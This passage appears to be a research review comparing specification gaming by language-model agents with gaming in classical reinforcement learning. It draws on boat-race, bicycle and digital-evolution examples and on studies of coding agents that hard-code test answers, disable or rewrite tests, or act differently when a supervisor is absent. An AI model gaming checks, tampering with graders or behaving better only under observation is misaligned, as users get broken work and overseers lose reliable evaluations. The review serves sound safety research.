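# How specification gaming by language-model agents differs from gaming in classical reinforcement learning

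## Specification gaming and the two kinds of agent

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an often-cited article from the AI company DeepMind. One of its examples is a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets good marks without learning the material. In another, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of lifting and placing the block, which is difficult, the arm flipped it over. This raised the bottom face and earned the reward.

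Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. The agents in their article learned by trial and error from a numerical reward, mostly in simulators, and brought no knowledge from text to the task. Since late 2024, researchers have reported similar exploits by language models that carry out tasks on a computer. These agents start with knowledge learned from text, and how much of the older theory applies to them is an open question.

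### Reward, policy and return

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it numerical feedback on what it does. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use as their starting point. At each time step $t$ the world is in some state: for the Lego task, the positions of the arm and the blocks. The agent takes an action, such as moving one joint. The world then passes to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. The return of a single run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

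$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its expected return, and training moves towards policies with higher value.

The designer's wishes enter this procedure only through the reward function, $R$, which is a proxy that a computer can calculate, such as the height of a block face. The true objective, $R^*$, is the function that would score behaviour as the designer really wants. Experimenters can sometimes write down both. In the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, the agent receives $R$ while the experimenter also keeps a hidden score, $R^*$. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts these puzzles for language models. Outside such puzzles, people usually have only an unwritten idea of $R^*$.

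Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true objective "hackable" if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the two functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi) > J_{R^*}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy score but lowers the true score. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen. Omitting the kitchen is harmless because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true score. Now suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, but their true values are 1 and 2.

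Harmless proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may adopt any policy, including ones that act at random, a proxy reward is unhackable only when it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward or when one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this standard is too strict to be useful, and calls for a definition that separates reasonable proxies from irrelevant ones and sets a level of true reward below which a policy counts as hacking. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a given agent will ever reach a bad policy. That depends on how the agent searches, which differs between the two kinds of agent.

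### How a language-model agent is made and run

In classical reinforcement learning, the agent starts with no knowledge of its task and takes thousands of small steps in a simulator that can be reset freely. Before a language model starts reinforcement learning, developers pretrain it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, divides the training after pretraining into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning uses worked examples to teach the model the form of a good answer. Preference tuning teaches it which answers people prefer, using a judge trained on human ratings. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned judge with a program, such as a unit test (a short piece of code that checks another piece of code) or an exact-match check on a mathematical answer.

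The vocabulary of states and actions still applies. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, gives the standard translation: each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and the transition consists of adding the new token to the text. For a problem $x$ and an answer $y$, a checking program returns a reward $r(x,y)$ of 0 or 1. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

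The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference version of it. The second term measures how far the two have diverged, and $\beta$ sets the weight on that divergence. So the optimizer starts from a policy that can already write prose and code, and this formulation penalizes moving away from it.

A trained model becomes an agent when developers surround it with software that lets it act, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the agent harness. The agent receives an instruction in ordinary language, writes out its reasoning, and calls a tool, such as a command that runs a program or opens a file. The result comes back as more text, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops. A grader then scores either the transcript of the run or the final state of the environment. The two can disagree, as when a flight-booking agent tells the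 customer that the flight is booked but the airline's database holds no reservation.

Graders may be people, other language models or ordinary code. Code is the natural choice for coding agents. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives the agent a reported bug from a real software project and runs the project's tests on the repair. The repair succeeds if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. The same kind of grader can be used in training, where its score changes the model's weights, or in an evaluation at inference time, where the weights stay fixed and the score is only recorded. In ordinary use there may be no grader.

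### Reward hacking and reward tampering

The older and more common name for gaming is "reward hacking". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) applied the term to a wide range of failures. For example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes might shut its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans might make messes to clean. The paper also included interference with the reward itself. Even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to be computed by a physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with enough access could alter that device and award itself points. This extreme case is known as wireheading.

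Later work calls interference reward tampering, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines as improper influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. This definition excludes merely gaming a reward function. An agent can tamper with the function, by rewriting its code or corrupting the feedback that trains it, or with the information the function receives about the world. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one part of the specification gaming problem. The boundary is not perfectly sharp because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, a reward function could in principle penalize tampering if the state it reads records the effects. Tampering would then be one more behaviour that the designer failed to rule out. In most cases, though, it is easy to tell whether a coding agent has tampered by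 rewriting the tests or has only written a bad program that passes them.

"Reward hacking" now has a narrow and a broad sense. The US standards agency NIST uses the narrow one, in which models in reinforcement learning converge on unintended solutions that earn high reward, and calls the exploitation of loopholes in evaluations cheating. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the broad one, which includes cheating in tests and in users' ordinary coding sessions, and even cases without reinforcement learning. For example, an image classifier that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, applies the single term to both a training-stage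 and an inference-stage form.

The online essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes the fullest case against the broad sense. It separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces behaviour that the developers did not want to reward, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it. The two often coincide, as when a model learns in training to special-case its tests. But a model that learns to flatter because its reward model favours flattery has exploited its training reward without cheating on any task. And models trained on documents about reward hacking become more likely to game tasks, even though no faulty reward has reinforced the gaming.

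The choice of term affects what people do about the problem. Someone who sees a model cheat on a test and infers that its training reward was faulty has assumed a cause that the behaviour alone cannot establish, and may spend effort repairing training environments when the trouble lies elsewhere. The narrow sense is also awkward, because a person who builds a task and sees a model exploit it would need to learn whether the score was used in training before knowing what to call the exploit. The most workable usage keeps "specification gaming" for the behaviour wherever it occurs, and "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a reward during training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) come close to this in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They study what they call deployment-time specification gaming, and they count an action as gaming if the model's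 developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function.

Both conditions matter. An unexpected solution may be a good one. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy, failed the evaluation as written, and got the customer a better result. The scoring condition is harder to apply. If a user asks an agent to fix a bug and the agent deletes the failing test, with no grader present, it is hard to say which measure the agent has done well on. Saying that passing tests is the implied measure in most software projects stretches the definition, and some cases like this are better described as plain disobedience or deception.

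### Hard-coded answers and four claims

In a simple example, a programmer asks an agent for a function that calculates postage from a parcel's weight and destination, and supplies twelve tests. After failing to get the pricing rule right, the agent opens the test file, copies the twelve expected prices, and writes a function that recognizes the test parcels and returns those prices. The function passes every test but returns the wrong postage for a thirteenth parcel. Here $R$ is the share of tests passed and $R^*$ is correct postage for any parcel.

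Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, reported in late 2025 that they had found specification gaming in the center's past evaluation records. Models had added test-specific logic to their programs or switched off the checks inside tests, which the report classes as "grader gaming", as distinct from looking up a leaked solution. In at least 0.2% of the records for SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded by disabling checks. In at least 4.8% of those for an internal cybersecurity benchmark, they succeeded by crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a task to provoke gaming. One of its unit tests expects a wrong answer, so a program that solves the stated problem correctly must fail it. The model has three attempts, sees the test results after each one, and in the default version may decline to submit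 any code. They tested frontier models on this task and in seven other settings, and every model gamed at least some of the time in most settings.

A classical learner could in principle arrive at the same postage function. Its route might differ from the language model's in four ways, though evidence could disprove each of them.

The classical learner would have to search blindly, producing failed programs until one happened to pass a test. Training would then make similar programs more likely. Rogero writes that simple algorithms found their exploits "more or less by accident". A language model has read a lot of code, including many test files, so a table of expected answers may be among the first shortcuts it produces. If knowledge can replace search, language models should game tasks they have never practised. Çağatan and Zhao report this in the gridworld puzzles, but their prompts withheld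 the goal of each puzzle, which makes it harder to tell gaming from ignorance of the goal.

Language models can also give reasons for their actions. A classical policy outputs only actions, so researchers must infer from its behaviour why it acted. A coding agent may write that the tests check only twelve parcels before it copies the expected prices. These written reasons help researchers only if they are related to whatever produced the action, and that needs separate evidence.

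The two kinds of agent also work in different surroundings. Designers of classical tasks commonly assume that the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. Krakovna and colleagues note that this assumption holds in a sandboxed simulator but fails in the real world. The postage agent works in the same file system as its tests, and with internet access it may also find a published solution. Open surroundings arguably change the kind of exploit available, making tampering an ordinary option rather than a theoretical worry. However, classical agents also violated their designers' assumptions by exploiting bugs in simulators.

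The last claim is about timing. A classical exploit enters the policy through weight updates over many runs. The postage agent can read the tests and settle on its shortcut within a single task, while its weights stay fixed. Training may still have shaped what looks like a choice made during use. In four pairs of openly available models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the version with more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gamed more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger in coding tasks than in other tasks, and all four pairs had been trained on coding problems. Their comparison does not show whether the models had practised similar exploits in training or had generalized from honest problem-solving. It also does not resolve the dispute over whether such models pursue reward itself.

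## How classical reinforcement learning finds exploits by trial and error

Classical reinforcement learning finds exploits the same way it finds any other high-scoring strategy. The agent tries different behaviors, and training makes the ones that scored well more frequent. This is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of algorithms.

The policy starts as a neural network with random weights, so the agent's first actions are close to random. A boat in a racing game swerves about, hits walls, and now and then knocks over a target worth points. Because the agent draws each action from the probabilities the network gives, runs differ from one another even while the weights stay fixed. After a batch of runs, the algorithm compares the return $G$ of each run with the batch average $\bar{G}$, and moves the weights $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

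$$(G - \bar{G}) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. Every action in an above-average run becomes a little more likely, including the useless ones, and every action in a below-average run becomes a little less likely. Only averaging over many runs separates the actions that earned points from those that happened to occur in the same runs. If the agent happens to find a rich source of points in one run, it goes there slightly more often in the next batch, which produces more high returns and more updates in the same direction. Training settles when no small change to the weights raises the expected return, and by then the agent may be doing little except collecting points from that source.

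The update uses only states, actions and returns. The same program with the same random numbers would therefore have produced the same weights even if the designer had wanted the boat to go in circles.

### A boat race with invented numbers

Whether training favours an exploit depends on how the returns compare. Imagine a racing game that awards points only for hitting targets. A boat that follows the course earns 20 points per time step for 20 steps, then crosses the finishing line, and the game ends. A boat that turns off into a lagoon can circle among targets that reappear after each hit. It earns only 10 points per step, but it never has to stop. The two returns are

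$$G_{\text{finish}} = \sum_{t=0}^{19} 20\gamma^t = \frac{20(1-\gamma^{20})}{1-\gamma}, \qquad G_{\text{circle}} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 10\gamma^t = \frac{10}{1-\gamma}$$

Circling is the better choice when $10 > 20(1-\gamma^{20})$, that is, when $\gamma^{20} > \tfrac{1}{2}$, or $\gamma$ is above about 0.966. Racing becomes the better choice again if the designer sets the bonus for finishing, given at step 20, above the value in the last column below.

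| Discount factor | Return from finishing | Return from circling | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 176 | 100 | none |
| 0.95 | 257 | 200 | none |
| 0.99 | 364 | 1,000 | 777 |
| 0.999 | 396 | 10,000 | 9,798 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 500 is not enough to make racing more rewarding than circling, even though all the targets on the course add up to only 400. Lowering the discount factor to 0.90 makes racing more rewarding, but it also makes the agent short-sighted, because a reward 20 steps away then counts for about 12% of its full value. A time limit doesn't solve the problem unless it is tight. Without discounting, circling earns more than racing in any game longer than 40 steps.

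These returns determine which policy is better, but training still has to reach it. Let $p$ be the probability that the boat turns into the lagoon, and suppose that a single weight controls $p$ through the usual S-shaped (logistic) function. The average push on that weight is then proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,(G_{\text{circle}} - G_{\text{finish}})$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0196 at $p = 0.02$ and 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, almost 13 times as large. An exploit can therefore stay rare for a long time and then become common quickly. If the agent almost never enters the lagoon, the push is close to zero however many points it could score there.

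### The boat, the bicycle and the hand

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect progress in the race, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players. This was more than anyone could score by completing the course normally, so the agent had learned the better policy for the reward it received.

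An earlier case involved a reward that researchers had added to make learning easier. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa, an algorithm that estimates the future return of each action instead of adjusting the action probabilities directly. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

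Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to a short chain of positions. The agent loses 1 point for every step, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and gains an extra 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then yields $(-1+3) + (-1) = +1$. With no discounting and no time limit, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more points than one that goes to the goal. Subtracting 3 points for each step backwards turns the gain of 1 into a loss of 2.

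An agent still learns by trial and error when human judgement replaces the written reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which an agent starts by acting randomly, and a person periodically compares two video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to these choices and trains the policy on it. Teaching a simulated figure to do a backflip took about 900 such judgements and less than an hour of the person's time. Meanwhile, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience, with the fitted function supplying the reward throughout.

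In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Training can produce this behavior without any intent to deceive, although OpenAI describes such policies as ones that "trick the evaluators". If some early clips happened to show the hand overlapping the object on the screen, and the evaluator preferred them, the fitted reward would have risen for that arrangement and later updates would have made it more common. The researchers fixed this problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

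### Exploits in digital evolution

Many of the best-known exploits come from evolutionary algorithms, which are closely related to reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs or programs, scores each one with a fitness function, and fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, selected from 90 that researchers submitted.

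Several of these exploits relied on faulty simulators. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. The physics simulator accumulated small errors during fast motion, and some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Others, bred for jumping, knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cables that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces too large for the program to store, so the recorded value rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. A team in Freiburg trained an agent on the Atari game Q\*bert, and it found a sequence of moves that finished the first level without advancing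 to the next. The platforms blinked and the agent kept scoring points, which raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The original game's developers had not known about the bug.

The accounts also include cases that look like the cheating of coding agents. A program called GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software, using the number of tests a repaired program passes as its fitness function. Given a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, after which it and all its rivals received perfect scores, so it gained no advantage. The deletion resulted from a random edit, whereas the same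 act by a coding agent would count as tampering and raise questions about motive.

The most elaborate case comes from Charles Ofria, who wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested each new mutant in isolation and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and halt, so they appeared not to replicate. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, which let some of them pass the test. Selection produced this concealment without any intent to deceive, because the test removed faster mutants that didn't hide their speed.

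### Stronger agents and sudden failures

Anecdotes can't show how often gaming happens or what makes it worse. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that correct reward design would matter more as algorithms improved, since a very good algorithm might find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments: highway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak in a city, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the wrong weights to the right considerations, some measured a different quantity, and one measured only part of the road. They trained agents on each proxy, scored them on the true reward, and varied the networks' parameter counts by two to four orders of magnitude.

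| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward fell? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed instead of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID | too little weight on health | no | no |
| COVID | political cost left out | yes | yes |
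| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Riverraid | added penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Glucose | health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

The clearest of the abrupt failures involved cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the cars stuck on the ramp raised the average commuting time. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition, in which the proxy score climbs sharply and the true score collapses once networks pass a certain size. Each network size was a separately trained agent, so the result describes a difference between weaker and stronger agents, not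 a change in one agent during training.

Other capabilities besides model size also affected true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, agents that could control acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. More frequent testing for infection gave the COVID agent better information but slightly reduced its true reward.

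Four of the nine proxies did no harm as networks grew, and the other five results depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true objective. In the glucose task, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. These networks count as failures because the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Many patients would prefer the "misaligned" treatment. The traffic result doesn't have this weakness, because hardly anyone would defend leaving cars stranded on a ramp.

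Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward does not rule out gaming, because the correlation describes only the situations the agent has visited so far, and optimization moves the agent to others. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs at two points, before 1% of training was complete and at the agent's highest proxy score. It was usually strong and positive, even in tasks where the agents gamed the proxy, though it was weaker at the second point. *Correlated Proxies* later found the same pattern in the traffic, COVID and glucose environments, which are still used as test beds, for instance in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

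### How blind the search is

"Blind search" describes the start of this process better than its result. Once an agent has scored by chance, updates favor the actions that led to the score, and a neural network applies what it learned to similar situations. The CoastRunners boat had to time its turns to the return of the targets, and the stranded cars exploited the way their absence indirectly affected traffic flow. Larger networks were better at finding such strategies in the traffic experiments, which would not be expected if the strategies were only lucky accidents.

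Trial-and-error search has no information about which outcomes count as doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organization that tests AI models, argues that the CoastRunners agent could not have known it was gaming, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. OpenAI's researchers had already recognized this problem in 2016. One remedy they proposed was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward from the fact that a race usually has a finish.

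Training does reflect the designer's wishes to some extent. A proxy that correlates with the true reward carries some information about it, and the grasping robot's reward came from people's judgements. But the agent receives this information only as a score, which doesn't separate the points the designer meant to give from those made available by an oversight. The boat, for example, received whatever points the game assigned to a target, whether the target was in the lagoon or on the course.

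## How prior knowledge changes the search for exploits

A classical agent must carry out an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. Suppose that an exploit takes $k$ exact steps, that the agent has $A$ actions to choose from at each step, and that it earns nothing until the last one. If it picks actions uniformly at random, its chance of success on each try is

$$P = A^{-k}$$

If an exploit requires one specific sequence of six actions, an agent that chooses randomly among ten actions at each step has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it on each try. After a million tries, there is still a 37% chance that the agent has not found it.

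A coding agent knows what a test file is and how to edit one, so it doesn't choose the steps of an exploit independently. Suppose it tries to rewrite the tests, which takes six steps, on 1% of its attempts, and gets each step right with probability 0.95. Its chance of success on any attempt is $0.01 \times 0.95^6$, or about one in 136, so training could begin to reinforce the exploit within a few hundred attempts.

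This calculation overstates the difference for many real exploits. If every correct step earned its own reward, and the agent kept what it had learned, random search would need about ten tries per step, or sixty in all. The CoastRunners boat faced roughly these conditions, since it earned points for each target it hit. Prior knowledge saves the most search when an exploit earns nothing until it is complete, for example when an agent has to find a test file, understand it and rewrite it.

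### What training can reinforce

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Researchers disagree about how much it adds to what a pretrained language model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics problems. The trained models did better when given a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise found that current training mostly preserves the set of problems a model can solve, though it notes the opposing view that training adds new abilities in areas where the original model was weak.

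*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a small share of tokens can reproduce most of the improvement from training. The researchers let a pretrained model write solutions to 120 math competition problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They did this at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the pretrained model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. These results are about solving math problems honestly, so they apply to exploits only by analogy. If the analogy holds, training mostly increases how often a model uses shortcuts it could already think of.

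*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on examples of an exploit makes it more likely to use that exploit during later reinforcement learning. The task was to write an arithmetic expression that uses given numbers to reach a target, and models could edit both the solution file and the file containing the test. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to game the test. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the same reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated, and the researchers' filter had kept them because they passed the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not gamed the test before, now did so in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak. Llama3.1-8B still almost never did.

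All eight models could presumably read a short Python test, so understanding test files was not enough for training to amplify the exploit. A model first had to be likely enough to try the exploit, and training on fewer than 200 examples made it that likely.

### The gridworlds in 2017 and 2026

The closest thing to a controlled comparison between the two kinds of agent uses the puzzles from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In each puzzle, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. Each puzzle has an observed reward, $R$, and a hidden score, $R^*$. In most of them, the agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 50 for reaching the goal.

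In Boat Race, the agent is meant to sail clockwise around a ring of eight tiles. It loses 1 point per step and earns 3 points for entering one of the four arrow tiles in the direction of its arrow. A full lap therefore yields $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$ points in eight steps. Moving on and off one arrow tile yields $3 - 2 = 1$ point every two steps, which is the same rate. A hidden score counts clockwise moves minus anticlockwise ones, so it rises with each lap but stays near zero when the agent moves back and forth.

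In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a penalty tile and a longer path avoids it. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is. Crossing the tile subtracts 30 points from the observed reward only when the supervisor is present, but it always subtracts 30 points from the hidden score.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each puzzle. Both learned to move back and forth in Boat Race and to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. Getting them to maximize even the observed reward took considerable tuning, because Rainbow explored by making random moves.

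Çağatan and Zhao gave the same puzzles to language models as text. They first tested four models with no training on the task, for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps each. In 50 steps of Boat Race, perfect laps would earn an observed score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 50, while moving back and forth would earn about the same observed score and a hidden score of about 0.

| Model | Boat Race, observed | Boat Race, hidden | Absent Supervisor, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden |
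|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that specification gaming appears without any training on the task. Late in one of their races, GPT-5-mini settled into a two-tile loop, even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking instead sailed almost perfect laps.

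The same model also showed that a good hidden score can come from a mistake. In a puzzle called Safe Interruptibility, one tile has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode, and a button disables the tile. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of 41.3, close to the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after being frozen that it had picked the item up.

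### Gaming or confusion

Çağatan and Zhao gave the models only the grid, the agent's symbol, the four moves and a short history, to stop them from recalling the published puzzles. The prompt contained no goal, rules or rewards, so the models may often have failed because of confusion rather than gaming.

The scores support this objection. An agent that games Boat Race should have a high observed score and a low hidden one, but all four models had hidden scores above their observed ones. Two of them scored below zero on both, so they mostly sailed the wrong way, which neither score rewards. In Absent Supervisor, the observed scores exceeded the hidden ones by 13 to 17 points. However, a model that always crosses the penalty tile will have a gap of about 15 points, because the two scores count the tile differently in half of the episodes. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models took the short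 path whether or not the supervisor was present, whereas an agent pursuing the observed reward would have taken the long path under supervision.

Çağatan and Zhao tested the objection by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its goal was to complete laps. Its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They conclude that the missing description was not the main problem, because the Thinking model scored 48.4 with no stated goal. But stating the goal in one sentence closed more than half of the gap between the two models. The observed score with the goal stated was only 6.8, so the remaining gap looks more like poor navigation than a successful exploit.

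A second study, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), gave its models more information. It explained the mechanics of five gridworlds to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash without mentioning safety. With the rules of Boat Race in the prompt, both models completed perfect laps by default, although moving back and forth would have earned the same reward. In Absent Supervisor, both usually still took the short path. Their scores match those of an agent that crosses the tile even under supervision, so this failure doesn't look like a response to the supervisor's absence either.

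Gallego's office version of Boat Race provides much clearer evidence of gaming than the bare grids do. An agent handles ten support tickets and earns 3 visible points for closing a ticket but only 1 for resolving it. The hidden score is −1 for closing and +1 for resolving. Without feedback from earlier rounds, both models closed every ticket in the final round, for a visible score of 30 and a hidden score of −10. They did this even though language models have read enough about customer support to know that closing a ticket does not fix the customer's problem, which is knowledge the bare grids did not provide.

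Leike and colleagues acknowledged that their puzzles could seem unfair to a classical agent, which has only the reward to go by. If the prompt includes clues such as the words "boat race", a language model could in principle work out the goal, which makes the puzzles a fairer test for it.

### Training on the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that compares each run with other runs of the same task. Before training, all four scored near the bottom and showed no consistent gap between the two scores, so the gap that appeared later came from training.

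In Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models ended with an observed score of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. These scores are close to what moving back and forth should produce. In Absent Supervisor, two of three runs of the 7B model reached an observed score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14B model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, although the researchers had to stop this run early for lack of computing power.

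The 14B model's scores suggest a more troubling policy than always taking the short path. A model that always crosses the tile can average at most 35 on the observed score and 20 on the hidden score, because the penalty subtracts an average of 15 points from the first and 30 from the second. The 14B model exceeded both limits, so it must often have avoided the tile under supervision and crossed it otherwise, which is the behavior Leike and colleagues designed the puzzle to detect.

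Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to the models' initial competence. A model that can read the grid goes straight to the nearest reward, finds a strategy that works, and stops exploring before it discovers the safe policy. They tried assigning credit to individual steps, prompting the model to explore, giving it a longer history and rewarding more varied output, but none of these helped. In another puzzle, Island Navigation, a mistaken belief steered the search. Smaller models mistook water for the goal, and because drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering for 50 steps, training reinforced walking into the water.

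Failed exploration is only part of the explanation. In Boat Race, laps earn no more observed reward than moving back and forth, so a model that discovered them would have had no incentive to switch. In Absent Supervisor, crossing the tile earns more than the safe policy whenever the supervisor is away, so better exploration would have helped a model find the unsafe policy. A2C and Rainbow explored at random and reached the same exploits.

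Prior knowledge therefore seems to have changed how the models reached the exploits more than which exploits they reached. This conclusion is tentative because Çağatan and Zhao did not train a classical agent alongside their models, and their episodes were half as long as those in the 2017 study, so we cannot tell from the two studies how much faster the language models searched. "Competence" also overstates the models' ability before training. The 7B model initially scored exactly −50 in Absent Supervisor, which means that it wandered for 50 steps in every episode without reaching the goal.

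### Gaming before and after reasoning training

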